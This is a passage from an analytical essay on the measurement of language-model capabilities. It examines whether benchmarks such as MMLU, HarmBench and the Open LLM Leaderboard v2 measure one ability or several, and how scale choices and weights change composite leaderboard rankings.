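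A permutation test is more informative. The researchers shuffled the answers 100 times to break the links between tasks, then compared the components of the real and shuffled data. Only eight components of the real data were larger than chance would explain. When they randomly split the models into halves, only the first component was clearly the same in both, with an average correlation of 0.86. The second averaged 0.69, and the rest were below 0.5.

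Even some of these eight could reflect differences in difficulty, but the second component probably represents a real difference, because it separates models specialised in code from general-purpose ones. I therefore read the BigCodeBench result as evidence of at least two dimensions, not 29.

### A safety benchmark that needs several abilities

A more direct test is to fit IRT models with one ability and with several, then compare how well they predict held-out answers. IRT estimates each item's difficulty separately, so differences in difficulty are less likely to show up as a second ability.

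Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, did this for HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. They used the answers of 81 models to 398 items from HELM Safety, Stanford's safety leaderboard. Of these items, 199 are direct requests, 99 are requests set in a longer context, and 100 are requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

The best model with one ability had a log-loss of 0.322 on the held-out answers, and a model with three abilities, one for each type, had 0.258. Log-loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the fitted model gave to what happened, so lower is better. These values correspond to typical probabilities of 72% and 77%. The three-ability model had the lower log-loss in all five random divisions of the data.

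The estimated abilities for direct and contextual requests had a correlation of 0.79, while copyright had weaker correlations with them, 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether a model memorised it, while refusing a dangerous request depends on how its developers trained it to behave. Two abilities still predicted better than one without the copyright items (0.278 against 0.293), so copyright only partly explains why one ability isn't enough.

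The single score also produced apparent differences between developers. Among OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same estimated overall ability, pass rates differed between the two companies on 13 items. When the researchers matched models separately on each type of item, pass rates differed on only one item. We would expect this if the single score mixed several abilities, although the separate matching may also have absorbed some real differences between the companies.

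Three related datasets in HELM Safety could not be tested this way because nearly every model passed nearly every item. The HarmBench result comes from a small group of related models, and two AI judges gave the marks. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) caution in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that benchmark data often differ from the human test data for which standard IRT methods were designed.

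In a separate analysis, *BenchMIRT* (Allen Institute for AI, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about HarmBench by applying multidimensional IRT to 100 open models and more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Without specifying which questions should go together, it found two main dimensions, which it interprets as general reasoning and safety. The same two dimensions appeared each time the analysis was repeated. HarmBench's direct and contextual requests aligned with the safety dimension, but its copyright requests did so much less.

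Two other safety benchmarks were mixed. In WildJailbreak, 250 of the 2,250 items are harmless requests that a model should answer, and these items aligned more with general reasoning. XSTest, which is split evenly between harmful requests and harmless ones that look harmful, correlated about equally with both dimensions (absolute correlations of 0.46 with reasoning and 0.53 with safety).

Scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning and hardly at all with safety. A benchmark like this could be perfectly unidimensional and still measure something other than what its users want to know.

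BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of held-out answers, compared with 70% for a method that assumed each model would do as well on every question as on the benchmark overall. The simpler method also ignores how hard each question is, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using two dimensions instead of one. Ai2 found that the plain average was slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking models on randomly chosen held-out questions. The dimensions depend on the choice of benchmarks, ten of which came from a safety suite. All the models date from March 2025 or earlier.

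### One ability or two in MMLU

MMLU is a harder case because its questions come so close to measuring one ability. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) analysed about 14 million answers from 1,000 open models to all 14,042 questions. It used the benchmark designers' division into 3,153 STEM questions (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and 10,889 others, fitted a statistical model with a separate ability for each group, and estimated the correlation between the two abilities.

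The correlation was 0.965, and the analysis left practically no chance that it was above 0.99. As a check, Paquin and Jain compared scores on random sets of 1,576 questions from each group and corrected for the unreliability of the scores. The corrected correlation was 0.977, with an interval from 0.974 to 0.980. They conclude that the two groups do not measure a single interchangeable ability.

Three results support that reading. Both correlation estimates are below 1, the value that strict unidimensionality requires. The two-ability model also predicted held-out answers better than a one-ability model, by a margin that chance is very unlikely to explain (*z* = 8.2). And some models have uneven profiles, such as Qwen2-72B, whose STEM ability was 0.88 standard deviations higher than its other ability.

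However, the same results also support the view that the departure from one dimension is small. A correlation of 0.965 means the two abilities share 93% of their variance, and for 83.5% of the models, the abilities were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other. Adding the second ability improved log-loss by 243.6 in total, but by only 0.00035 per answer across 703,696 held-out answers. With so many answers, even a trivial departure from one dimension will be statistically significant. In HarmBench, with copyright items excluded, the second ability improved log-loss by 0.015 per answer, about 40 times as much.

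Paquin and Jain also considered someone who picks the 50 best models by overall MMLU score for STEM work. Of those 50, 46 were also in the top 50 on non-STEM questions, but only 39 were in the top 50 on STEM questions. The other 11, or 22%, took the place of models that did better on STEM.

Much of the 22% displacement comes from having fewer STEM questions. Random sets of 3,153 questions displaced 14.4% on average, and random sets of 19 whole subjects, the number in STEM, displaced 22.4%. An arbitrary selection of subjects would therefore have displaced about as much as the STEM division did. Paquin and Jain present the 22% as a practical drawback of using one score, not as independent evidence of two abilities.

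They also argue that MMLU mainly measures factual retrieval, not reasoning, but their evidence for this is weaker. They tried to predict each question's difficulty from nine features of its wording. After all corrections, only the density of named entities had clearly different effects in STEM and other questions. STEM questions with a higher density tended to be harder, which was not true of the other questions. Together, the nine features explained less than 4% of the variation in difficulty.

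More importantly, this analysis is about why questions are hard, which does not show whether models differ in more than one ability. Models can rank in the same order on two questions that are hard for different reasons. Paquin and Jain acknowledge that differences between questions do not prove that the models' abilities are incomparable. They also found that complex chains of reasoning in STEM questions lowered strong models' success slightly more than weak models'. In their equation, this amounts to lower discrimination on those questions, which a statistical model with a single ability already allows.

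A better reason for caution is that STEM against non-STEM is only one possible division. A second ability that mattered equally in both groups would leave the correlation between them high. There are signs that model families differ in such an ability. For models from the Yi, Mixtral and Solar families, 30% to 45% of the questions were moderately or much easier or harder than for Llama models of similar overall ability. Takayama and Shimizu noticed a similar pattern within a single MMLU subject, high school government and politics, where models with similar average results had different estimated abilities and those derived from Mistral mostly formed a separate band.

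The wide range of models also raises the correlation. The 1,000 models have from 3.2 million to more than 180 billion parameters, and the largest are better than the smallest at nearly everything. If a group of leading models varied half as much in what the two abilities have in common, but just as much in what is specific to each, the correlation would fall from 0.965 to 0.87. Someone choosing between a few strong models might therefore need separate scores, even if one score is enough to rank all 1,000.

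On balance, it seems reasonable to treat MMLU's STEM and non-STEM questions together as nearly unidimensional for a broad population of models, and to report the STEM score separately for anyone who needs it.

### The argument from a shared training objective

There is a theoretical reason to expect results like those for MMLU. Hardy and colleagues, in their paper on bad benchmark items, point out that language models, unlike people, share a basic training objective, which is to predict the next piece of Internet text. Developers later train the models to follow instructions and produce answers that people prefer, but the researchers hypothesise that the original objective still dominates performance across many benchmarks. If so, one latent ability may be enough to explain the scores, or may at least far outweigh the others.

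Hardy and colleagues say that they validate this assumption on five MMLU subjects, but they don't report comparing statistical models that have one ability with models that have several. They show that their method for detecting bad items, which presupposes one dominant ability, works well. On those subjects, it ranked a randomly chosen bad item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one 86% of the time. This is indirect support at best, since the method should also work when a benchmark measures several abilities with strong positive correlations. They advise applying it within topics or subscales if a benchmark is strongly multidimensional.

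A shared training objective does not imply a single dimension, because dimensionality depends on how models differ. One dimension would be enough if models differed only in how thoroughly they had learned to predict text, perhaps because some were larger. But they also differ in their training data and in what developers do afterwards. For example, a company can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests without making it better at physics.

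The evidence fits this distinction fairly well. MMLU and MMLU-Pro mostly test knowledge that a model can acquire by predicting text, and models rank almost identically across their subjects. Refusal depends much more on later training. Stewart and colleagues needed several abilities to account for it, and Ai2 found that it had a dimension separate from reasoning. The second component of BigCodeBench, which distinguishes code specialists from general-purpose models, also points to differences in training. The shared objective is therefore a good reason to expect one dominant ability in tests of general knowledge, but not to assume one for behaviour that developers train separately.

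## The general factor across benchmarks

A benchmark that mixes several abilities can still contribute to a useful overall score if models that do well on it also do well on most other benchmarks. Defenders of composites can offer some evidence about internal structure, because benchmark scores correlate so strongly that a single factor accounts for most of the differences between models. An average across benchmarks would mainly reflect this factor, and one number might be enough.

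### Evidence for a single factor

Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people's scores on different cognitive tests all correlated positively, and proposed that a single general ability, *g*, explained this. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) looked for common factors behind language models' scores. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a general factor in the scores of 591 models on 12 benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that this factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, compared with the 40% to 60% typical of human tests. Ilić and Gignac called it achievement rather than intelligence because it resembled acquired knowledge more than the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

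In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed newer data from Artificial Analysis, the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance. The loadings ranged from 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, to 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam. Terminal-Bench, in which models carry out tasks on a command line, had a loading of 0.83, so the factor extends beyond exam questions.

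These loadings let us work out how well a plain average would measure the factor. If the ten benchmarks have nothing else in common and we first give their scores equal spread, then

correlation of average with factor = *S* / √(*S*² + *U*)

where *S* is the sum of the loadings, 8.64, and *U* is the sum of the variances that the factor leaves unexplained, 2.50. The result is 0.98. For these models and benchmarks, even an elaborate statistical method could hardly measure the factor better than an average does.

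However, this analysis used only one score per benchmark, so it can't separate an ability specific to one benchmark from chance. Both are part of the unexplained quarter of the variance. The bifactor model, which has a general ability and a specific one for each benchmark, also implies a single factor across benchmark scores, because its specific abilities are uncorrelated. Researchers need the answers to individual items to distinguish it from a model with a single ability.

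The factor also depends on which tasks researchers include. Haznitrama and colleagues tested models on Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the solver completes a three-by-three grid of patterns. Accuracy on the image version correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on eleven standard benchmarks, though this is a rough estimate from at most ten models. Their full set of three psychological tests correlated at 0.86 with the same average.

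Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors instead of one. They scored 60 models on 44 tasks, including summaries and legal and medical questions, and gave the factors names such as "long-document comprehension" and "graduate-level reasoning". Two models with almost the same rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, had clearly different profiles across the eight factors.

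The larger number of factors comes partly from the counting rule. Maimon and colleagues kept factors with an eigenvalue above 1, which explain more variance than a single task, and aimed to cover 85% of the total variance. With 44 tasks and only 60 models, even random scores would produce eigenvalues of up to about 3.4. Parallel analysis corrects for this. A wider range of tasks also leaves room for more factors, and one of the eight could still be much larger than the rest.

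### Whether the factor is weakening

Krakauer examined how the general factor has changed as models have developed. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, but only 42% of the model-benchmark pairs had scores. His main analysis uses the 19 models with scores on all of MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, GPQA Diamond and the programming benchmark HumanEval. The first principal component accounted for 90% of the variance.

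Some of that 90% reflects progress over time. A model from 2025 usually beats one from 2023 on every benchmark, which makes the benchmarks correlate even if they measure different things. When Krakauer subtracted the score expected from each model's release date, the share fell to 77%.

Krakauer also found that the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% among seven released between April and September 2024. He attributes the fall to specialization, as developers who had all been scaling up similar designs began to diverge in architecture, reasoning methods and use of tools. His figure for the period after September 2024 is 64%, based on only four models and four benchmarks.

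These samples are too small to establish a decline. With seven models, a correlation of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.2. In Krakauer's permutations, random scores for seven models on five benchmarks give a first component of 58% or more about one time in twenty. The models from mid-2024 may also have been closer together in overall ability, which would lower the first component's share without any specialization. A test for a turning point gave a *p*-value of 0.004, but Krakauer cautions that it compares overlapping sets of models. No second component passed his permutation test in any of the seven analyses where he could apply it.

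After removing the first component, Krakauer found that seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, with a mean of −0.24. He takes this as another sign of specialization and concludes that models gain some skills at the expense of others. But arithmetic alone would produce almost exactly this mean. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weight in the first component, so removing it leaves each model with five remainders that add up to about zero. If they added up to exactly zero and had equal variances, their average correlation would be −0.25.

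The remaining positive correlations are more informative. The correlation was still 0.59 between MATH and GPQA Diamond, and 0.53 between GSM8K and HumanEval. The benchmarks in each pair may share something beyond the general factor, although 19 models are too few to be sure.

### Six possible structures

Hardy and colleagues used the item-level answers from v2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard to compare six structures. In the equations below, *g* is general ability, *f* is the ability behind one benchmark, and *s* is an ability that is specific to one benchmark and unrelated to *g*. The equations omit the item constants.

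| Structure | Strength of response to an item | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | loading × *f* + noise, with every *f* uncorrelated | Each benchmark has its own ability, unrelated to the others |
| General factor | loading × *g* + noise | One ability lies behind all six benchmarks |
| Hierarchical | loading × *f* + noise, where *f* = weight × *g* + remainder | General ability affects answers only through the benchmark abilities |
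| Correlated factors | loading × *f* + noise, with correlations allowed between the *f*s | Benchmark abilities are distinct but related |
| Bifactor | general loading × *g* + specific loading × *s* + noise, with every *s* uncorrelated | Each answer depends directly on general ability and on one specific ability |
| Correlated bifactor | as for bifactor, with correlations allowed between the *s*s | Specific abilities may also be related to one another |

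Each structure predicts a pattern of correlations between the continuous strengths of response. If the benchmark abilities are independent, items from different benchmarks do not correlate. With a single general factor, the correlation between two items is the product of their loadings, whichever benchmarks they come from. In the bifactor structure, the correlation also depends on whether the items share a benchmark. Two items with general loadings of 0.6 and specific loadings of 0.4 correlate at 0.36 if they come from different benchmarks, and at 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 if they come from the same one.

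The hierarchical structure is a restricted form of the bifactor structure. It assumes that general ability affects answers only through the ability each benchmark measures, so the ratio of general to specific loadings must be the same for every item in a benchmark. The bifactor structure allows this ratio to vary, so one IFEval item can depend mostly on general ability and another mostly on skill at following instructions.

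Fitting these structures to every item at once would be impractical, so Hardy and colleagues drew 400 random samples, each with a small number of items from every benchmark, and fitted all six structures to each sample. They then combined the results in a regression that accounted for differences between samples. A structure that fit well only because of a few unusual items would not fit well consistently across the samples.

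### How well the structures fit

The table shows the combined results from one of the researchers' two estimation methods. The last column shows what happened to the fit when they shuffled the items between benchmarks.

| Structure | CFI | RMSEA | SRMR | Change in CFI after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | 0.344 | 0.090 | 0.215 | −0.231 |
| General factor | 0.760 | 0.059 | 0.131 | not applicable |
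| Hierarchical | 0.803 | 0.054 | 0.123 | −0.025 |
| Correlated factors | 0.804 | 0.054 | 0.123 | −0.025 |
| Bifactor | 0.843 | 0.049 | 0.113 | −0.046 |
| Correlated bifactor | 0.886 | 0.043 | 0.096 | −0.017 |
| Conventional cutoff | at least 0.95 | at most 0.06 | at most 0.08 | |

The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better a structure fits than a model in which no items correlate:

CFI = 1 − (misfit of the structure / misfit of the model without correlations)

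A value of 1 means perfect fit. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit relative to the number of ways the structure could have failed. The standardized root mean square residual (SRMR) is the typical gap between observed and predicted correlations. Hardy and colleagues have corrected a transcription error in the RMSEA values from an earlier version of the paper.

A single general factor removes 76% of the misfit, and adding a specific factor for each benchmark raises this to 84%. Most of what the items have in common therefore appears to be general, and to that extent the results support the defenders of a single score.

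The bifactor structure fit significantly better than every simpler structure in all the samples, but it has twice as many loadings as the general-factor structure, so it can fit any data more closely. As with MMLU, there is also so much data that statistical significance alone means little.

In absolute terms, the bifactor structure meets the conventional RMSEA cutoff but misses the CFI and SRMR cutoffs by a wide margin. An SRMR of 0.113 means that its predicted correlations are typically off by about 0.11. The correlated bifactor structure, the most flexible of the six, also misses the CFI and SRMR cutoffs.

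Hardy and colleagues argue against judging the structures by fixed cutoffs. Researchers derived these cutoffs from simulations with 200 to 500 test takers and fewer than 30 items, whereas each of Hardy and colleagues' samples has thousands of models and at least 30 items. With so much data, they argue, trivial discrepancies can inflate RMSEA without changing the substantive conclusion. They choose a structure using a wider set of evidence, including predictions of held-out answers.

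The objection has some force, because cutoffs from one kind of data may not suit another. But its main example is RMSEA, the only index on which the bifactor structure meets the cutoff. Large samples do not inflate SRMR (small ones do) or lower CFI, so the missed cutoffs probably reflect real correlations that the structure fails to reproduce. These misses matter little when comparing the six structures, since all six are fitted to the same items. They matter more to anyone who wants to treat the estimated general factor as an accurate measurement.

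Predicting held-out answers doesn't settle whether the benchmarks share a general factor. Hardy and colleagues measured prediction by AUC, the probability that a correct answer receives a higher predicted chance of success than a wrong one. The bifactor structure and independent factors both reached an AUC of 0.95, while the general factor alone reached 0.90. Independent factors can predict this well because a model's other IFEval answers are enough to predict a held-out one, whether or not IFEval has anything in common with MATH.

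The AUC was only 0.73 for the correlated factors and 0.77 for the correlated bifactor structure. Hardy and colleagues treat poor prediction as a sign of overfitting, and it is one reason they prefer the simpler bifactor structure to the correlated one. But independent factors are correlated factors with all the correlations set to zero, so allowing correlations should not make predictions this much worse. A problem in estimating the models' abilities seems at least as likely as overfitting.

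In the bifactor structure, the median reliability of the estimated factors was 0.85 for general ability, 0.68 for IFEval, 0.62 for MATH, and between 0.25 and 0.29 for the other four benchmarks. The reliability of the MMLU-Pro factor fell from 0.69 when it was independent to 0.29 once the general factor was included. With samples this small, there is little sign of a distinct MMLU-Pro ability, whereas IFEval and MATH each measure something that the general factor does not capture.

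Hardy and colleagues say that many leaderboards naively assume independent factors, and conclude that current reporting underestimates how strongly benchmarks are related. Leaderboards probably don't assume this. A school report lists physics and mathematics separately without implying that they are unrelated, and averaging benchmarks to estimate general ability requires them to be related. The independent-factors model's low CFI of 0.344 therefore refutes a view that few people hold. It is fairer to compare the bifactor structure with a single general factor, and the difference in fit between those two is much smaller.

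### Shuffling items between benchmarks

A flexible structure may fit well even if its groups of items are meaningless. To check for this, Hardy and colleagues randomly reassigned the items in each sample to the six benchmarks, keeping the number of items in each benchmark the same, and refitted the structures. An "IFEval" group might then contain questions from GPQA, MATH and MuSR. If the specific factors represent benchmark abilities, the fit should be much worse after the reassignment.

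Shuffling items across benchmarks lowered the bifactor structure's CFI by only 0.046, from 0.843 to about 0.80, so most of its fit does not depend on knowing which benchmark an item came from. This is partly because shuffling leaves the general factor untouched. The test also shows that the specific factors can fit correlations within arbitrary groups of items. Hardy and colleagues conclude that benchmark labels only partly explain what items share beyond general ability, and that some of what the labels leave unexplained is shared across benchmarks.

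The labels look more useful if we consider only what the specific factors add. Adding them to the general factor raises the CFI by 0.083, from 0.760 to 0.843. With shuffled labels the gain is 0.037, so a little under half of the improvement comes from the model's added flexibility and the rest depends on the true labels. Benchmark membership therefore accounts for a small but real part of the total structure.

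### What a general factor could be

A factor summarises correlations, and different causes can produce the same correlations. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g*, the statistical regularity, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that causes it. The studies described so far provide evidence for psychometric *g* but do not establish psychological *g*.

Model size is one obvious common cause. Hardy and colleagues found that general ability rises steeply with the number of parameters. If larger models are better at both algebra and reading mysteries, scores on the two will correlate across models of different sizes, even if the skills have nothing else in common. Release date can have the same effect, as Krakauer's adjustment for it suggests. Models released within a few months of one another still show a strong first component, which he regards as evidence against a purely statistical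 explanation. But those models also differed in size and had overlapping training data.

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed another explanation in 1916. Suppose there are 1,000 small, unrelated skills, which Thomson's followers call bonds, and each benchmark draws on a random half of them. Any two benchmarks will share about 250 of the 500 skills each requires, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. A factor analysis would find one general factor, although the skills are independent and no single ability exists.

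Thomson's theory can reproduce the loadings that Haznitrama and colleagues found. If a benchmark draws on a proportion *p* of all the skills, its loading is √*p*. GPQA Diamond's loading of 0.94 would mean that it draws on 89% of the skills, and the 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam would mean 59%. For language models, the small skills might be facts and patterns learned from text. We can't tell from the loadings alone whether they come from many small skills or a single ability.

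A third possibility is mutualism, in which skills start out unrelated but help one another develop. Suppose coding and mathematics each improve by 0.3 units for every unit of the other. Even if starting levels in the two are independent across models, the final levels will have a correlation of 2 × 0.3 / (1 + 0.3²), or 0.55.

These explanations are all compatible with using an average to summarise past results, but they lead us to expect different future results. If one capacity caused all the scores, improving it would raise scores on every benchmark, including new ones. If Thomson was right, training that adds a few hundred skills would help only on benchmarks that use them, and a new benchmark that draws on other skills could rank the models quite differently.

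The bifactor structure may also exaggerate the general factor. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that it is known to do so with human data, and that nobody has studied whether it does with language models. The risk arises because the specific factors are uncorrelated and each belongs to one benchmark, so only the general factor can account for a correlation caused by something that several benchmarks share but others lack.

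On v2, the general factor could include skill at choosing between options, because MMLU-Pro, GPQA and MuSR are all multiple-choice, while IFEval and MATH require the model to write its own answer. This difference in format may help explain why IFEval and MATH have the two most reliable specific factors, although their content also differs from that of the other benchmarks.

### When the correlation between MATH and MuSR reverses

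The general factor also depends on which models researchers include. Sha and Zhao found that all 15 correlations between the six v2 benchmarks were positive across 4,576 models, with a rank correlation of about 0.5 between MATH and MuSR. In a group of 188 models with public scores for each subtask, which over-represents well-known models, the correlation between MATH and MuSR was −0.64, with an interval from −0.71 to −0.54. Five other pairs also had clearly negative correlations in this group, but BBH and MMLU-Pro still ranked models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96 in both groups.

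In their introduction, Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal to model size, but their results contradict this. When they controlled for size, the correlation fell to 0.32 among the 3,502 models in the full population whose size they could determine, and was −0.625 in the smaller group. Size explains part of the positive correlation but almost none of the negative one. They later suggest that selection or training styles may be responsible.

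Selection alone could have this effect. If detailed results were available mainly for models with high overall scores, a model that was weak on MATH would usually need to be strong on something else to be included. Scores on different benchmarks could then correlate negatively among the selected models even though they correlate positively among all models. Sha and Zhao don't test this explanation.

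Whatever the cause, a negative correlation limits what any single score can do. If we give two benchmarks equal spread and add them, the correlation of the sum with each is

√((1 + *r*) / 2)

where *r* is the correlation between the benchmarks. Sha and Zhao prove that no other positive weights can raise the lower of the two correlations above this value. With *r* = 0.5, the sum has a correlation of 0.87 with both MATH and MuSR. With *r* = −0.64, the figure is 0.42, so even the best compromise says little about either benchmark.

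The general factor also varies in strength within the full population. Sha and Zhao sorted the models by composite score and analysed them 500 at a time. The effective dimensionality of the six scores was 1.4 among upper-middle models but 2.5 among the strongest, so a single composite score leaves out more about the strongest models than about those just below them.

The correlations that matter when choosing a model are those among the models being considered. Sha and Zhao suggest that someone deciding whether to replace a 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one can expect scores on MATH and MuSR to improve together. Among the 111 models in the smaller group with 14 to 35 billion parameters, the two scores had a correlation of −0.68, so they advise anyone choosing in that range to check both.

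## Commensurability of points on different benchmarks

When two models are close overall, each usually scores higher than the other on some benchmarks, even if a single factor accounts for most of the differences in a large collection of models. Averaging ranks the two by offsetting points gained on one benchmark against points lost on another. The result is an amount of capability only if the points are commensurable, which involves three requirements.

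The benchmarks must reflect a common quantity. Height and weight do not, so adding 180 centimetres to 80 kilograms gives 260, which is not an amount of anything. Each benchmark must also have equal intervals, so that a rise from 80% to 90% represents as much of the quantity as a rise from 40% to 50%. Finally, the units must match, so that ten points on one benchmark represent as much as ten points on another. Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers both measure temperature at equal intervals, but if we averaged their readings, the Fahrenheit thermometer would have 1.8 times as much influence.

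Hardy and colleagues describe the assumption as benchmark totals being "commensurate indicators of a smaller set of underlying capabilities", which is closest to the requirement that benchmarks measure a common quantity. The strong general factor supports that requirement, at least roughly. It does not show that the benchmarks' units match, because multiplying every MATH score by ten would leave all the correlations between benchmarks unchanged.

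### Scale types and meaningful conclusions

In the 1940s the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by how freely we may change the numbers without misrepresenting what we measured.

| Scale | Permissible rescaling | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any relabelling that keeps different things different | Whether two things are the same | A model's developer |
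| Ordinal | Any change that preserves order | Which is larger | Places in a ranking |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant | Ratios of differences | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | Ratios | Running time |

Hand (1996), in *Statistics and Theory of Measurement*, summarizes Stevens's rule that, because inches and centimetres are equally legitimate, researchers should use only statistics that do not depend on which unit they chose. In *Basic Measurement Theory*, Suppes and Zinnes turned the rule into a definition, under which a numerical statement is meaningful if no permissible rescaling changes whether it is true. "Today is twice as warm as yesterday" fails this test, because 20 degrees Celsius is twice 10, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. "The temperature rose twice as much on Monday as on Tuesday"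 passes, because converting to Fahrenheit does not change the ratio between the two rises.

To apply the definition, we need to know which rescalings are permissible. In *Foundations of Measurement* (1971), Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky derive the permissible rescalings from observable relations. For example, the length of two rods laid end to end must equal the sum of their lengths, and only a change of unit preserves such sums. In *Representational Measurement Theory*, Luce and Suppes describe the general aim as recoding observations into familiar mathematical structures in a reasonably unique way.

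A benchmark score that counts correct answers is on a ratio scale, since 60 correct answers are twice as many as 30, but this doesn't make it a ratio scale of ability. Nobody knows how to add two abilities the way we add two lengths by laying rods end to end. We therefore can't infer that a model with 60 correct answers has twice the ability of a model with 30, or that going from 30 to 60 is the same gain in ability as going from 60 to 90. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that scores may be only ordinal measures of ability, which can show that one model is probably better than another, but not by how much.

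Some statisticians reject Stevens's scheme. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that its users have not addressed the original criticisms and ignore decades of developments in data analysis. Their objection is a good reason not to ban averages of ordinal data, and the average of two benchmark scores accurately describes those two scores. But it does not justify a conclusion about capability that another, equally defensible choice of scale would reverse.

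### When rescaling changes the winner

Suppose model A scores 90% and 40% on two benchmarks, and model B scores 80% and 48%. Each question in the second benchmark has four options, so guessing would earn 25%.

| Method | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of raw scores | 65.0 | 64.0 | A |
| Average after correcting the second benchmark for guessing | 55.0 | 55.3 | B |
| Average log-odds | 0.90 | 0.65 | A |
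| Geometric mean of raw scores | 60.0 | 62.0 | B |

The correction for guessing turns the second pair of scores into 20 and 30.7. It subtracts 25 points from both models' scores, which doesn't affect their order, and then multiplies the remainders by 4/3. B's lead on the second benchmark grows from 8 points to 10.7, which exceeds A's lead of 10 on the first. The correction therefore affects the ranking only by changing the benchmark's weight. On v2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, it makes an extra percentage point on GPQA worth 1.33 times as much as one on MATH, and a point on MMLU-Pro 1.11 times as much.

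A leads on log-odds because they stretch differences near 0% and 100%. Going from 80% to 90% raises the odds of success from 4 to 9, while going from 40% to 48% raises them only from 0.67 to 0.92. Log-odds are the natural scale if success follows a logistic curve, as in the Rasch model. A still leads on this scale after the correction for guessing, by 0.41 to 0.29.

Each method has merits, and the models' answers are the same under each. The ranking can also reverse for any two models that each lead on one of two benchmarks. If A leads by 10 points on the first and B leads by 8 on the second, multiplying scores on the second by more than 10/8 puts B ahead overall. The order stays the same under every rescaling only if one model leads on both benchmarks.

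Computer engineers met this problem long before language models existed, when they compared machines by timing several programs, dividing each time by that of a reference machine, and averaging the ratios. *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, a 1986 paper by Philip Fleming and John Wallace, showed that the ranking could depend on the choice of reference. Suppose one machine needs 10 and 40 seconds for two programs, and another needs 20 seconds for each. Relative to the first machine, the second has ratios of 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so the second seems 25% slower. Relative to the second machine, the first has ratios of 0.5 and 2, so the first seems 25% slower.

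Fleming and Wallace recommended the geometric mean, which multiplies the ratios and takes the root. Here it gives 1 in both cases, and it always ranks machines in the same order whichever one serves as the reference. This works because running times have a true zero and only their unit is arbitrary. On a benchmark, a correction for guessing changes the zero as well as the unit. If the first benchmark's questions had two options each, the correction would turn A's 90 and B's 80 into 80 and 60. With the second benchmark left uncorrected, A would then have the higher geometric mean, 56.6 to 53.7, whereas B has the higher one when neither benchmark is corrected.

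### How equal weights become unequal

A leaderboard can give every benchmark the same official weight and still let one of them decide most of the ranking. A benchmark's share of the variance of an average is

share = weight × covariance of benchmark with average / variance of average

Suppose a leaderboard averages two uncorrelated benchmarks with equal weight, and scores have a standard deviation of 20 points on the first and 5 on the second. The first benchmark then accounts for 400/425, or 94%, of the variance in the average. The average has a correlation of 0.97 with the first benchmark and 0.24 with the second. A benchmark on which nearly every model scores between 85% and 95% therefore has little influence on the ranking if scores on the other benchmarks vary much more, even when all the benchmarks have equal weight.

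Dividing each benchmark's scores by their standard deviation before averaging equalizes the spreads, but the unit then depends on which other models are in the table. With standard deviations of 20 and 15, model A's 10-point lead on the first benchmark becomes 0.50 standard deviations and model B's 8-point lead on the second becomes 0.53, so B ranks first. If new submissions raise the second standard deviation to 18, B's lead shrinks to 0.44 and A ranks first.

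Artificial Analysis also chooses a unit when it divides its ratings for the office tasks in AA-Briefcase by 2,000. Under the usual Elo formula, a model rated 200 points above another wins 76% of their comparisons. Dividing by 2,000 turns that gap into 10 points out of 100, which becomes 1.5 points on the index at a weight of 15%. A divisor of 1,000 would have made it 3 points, doubling the effect of the office tasks without changing their official weight.

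Near-duplicate benchmarks also change the effective weights. If two of six benchmarks are identical and the other four are uncorrelated with them and with one another, the identical pair has a third of the official weight. If scores on all six have the same spread, the pair accounts for half the variance of the average.

BBH and MMLU-Pro, which rank the v2 models almost identically, are nearly such a pair. Sha and Zhao found that the six v2 scores have an effective dimensionality of 1.7, and that leaving out MMLU-Pro changes it by less than 0.02. Leaving out IFEval changes it by 0.30, more than leaving out any other benchmark does. They divided 1.7 by 6 and concluded that only 28% of the reported scores carry independent information.

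That conclusion is too strong, because effective dimensionality is not a count of scores. It also treats agreement between benchmarks purely as waste. If the aim is to measure one common quantity, we should hope for agreement, and a second measurement of the same thing reduces error. The duplication is a problem for someone who believes the composite gives six different abilities equal weight.

### How much the v2 ranking depends on the weights

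Sha and Zhao tested how much the choice of weights matters for the 4,576 models on v2. They drew 10,000 random sets of weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates positive weights that add up to 1. The distribution's concentration parameter controls how close the weights are to equal. Each benchmark's weight averages 16.7%, with a standard deviation determined by the concentration.

| Concentration | Standard deviation of a benchmark's weight | Trials in which the leader changed |
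|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.8 percentage points | 12% |
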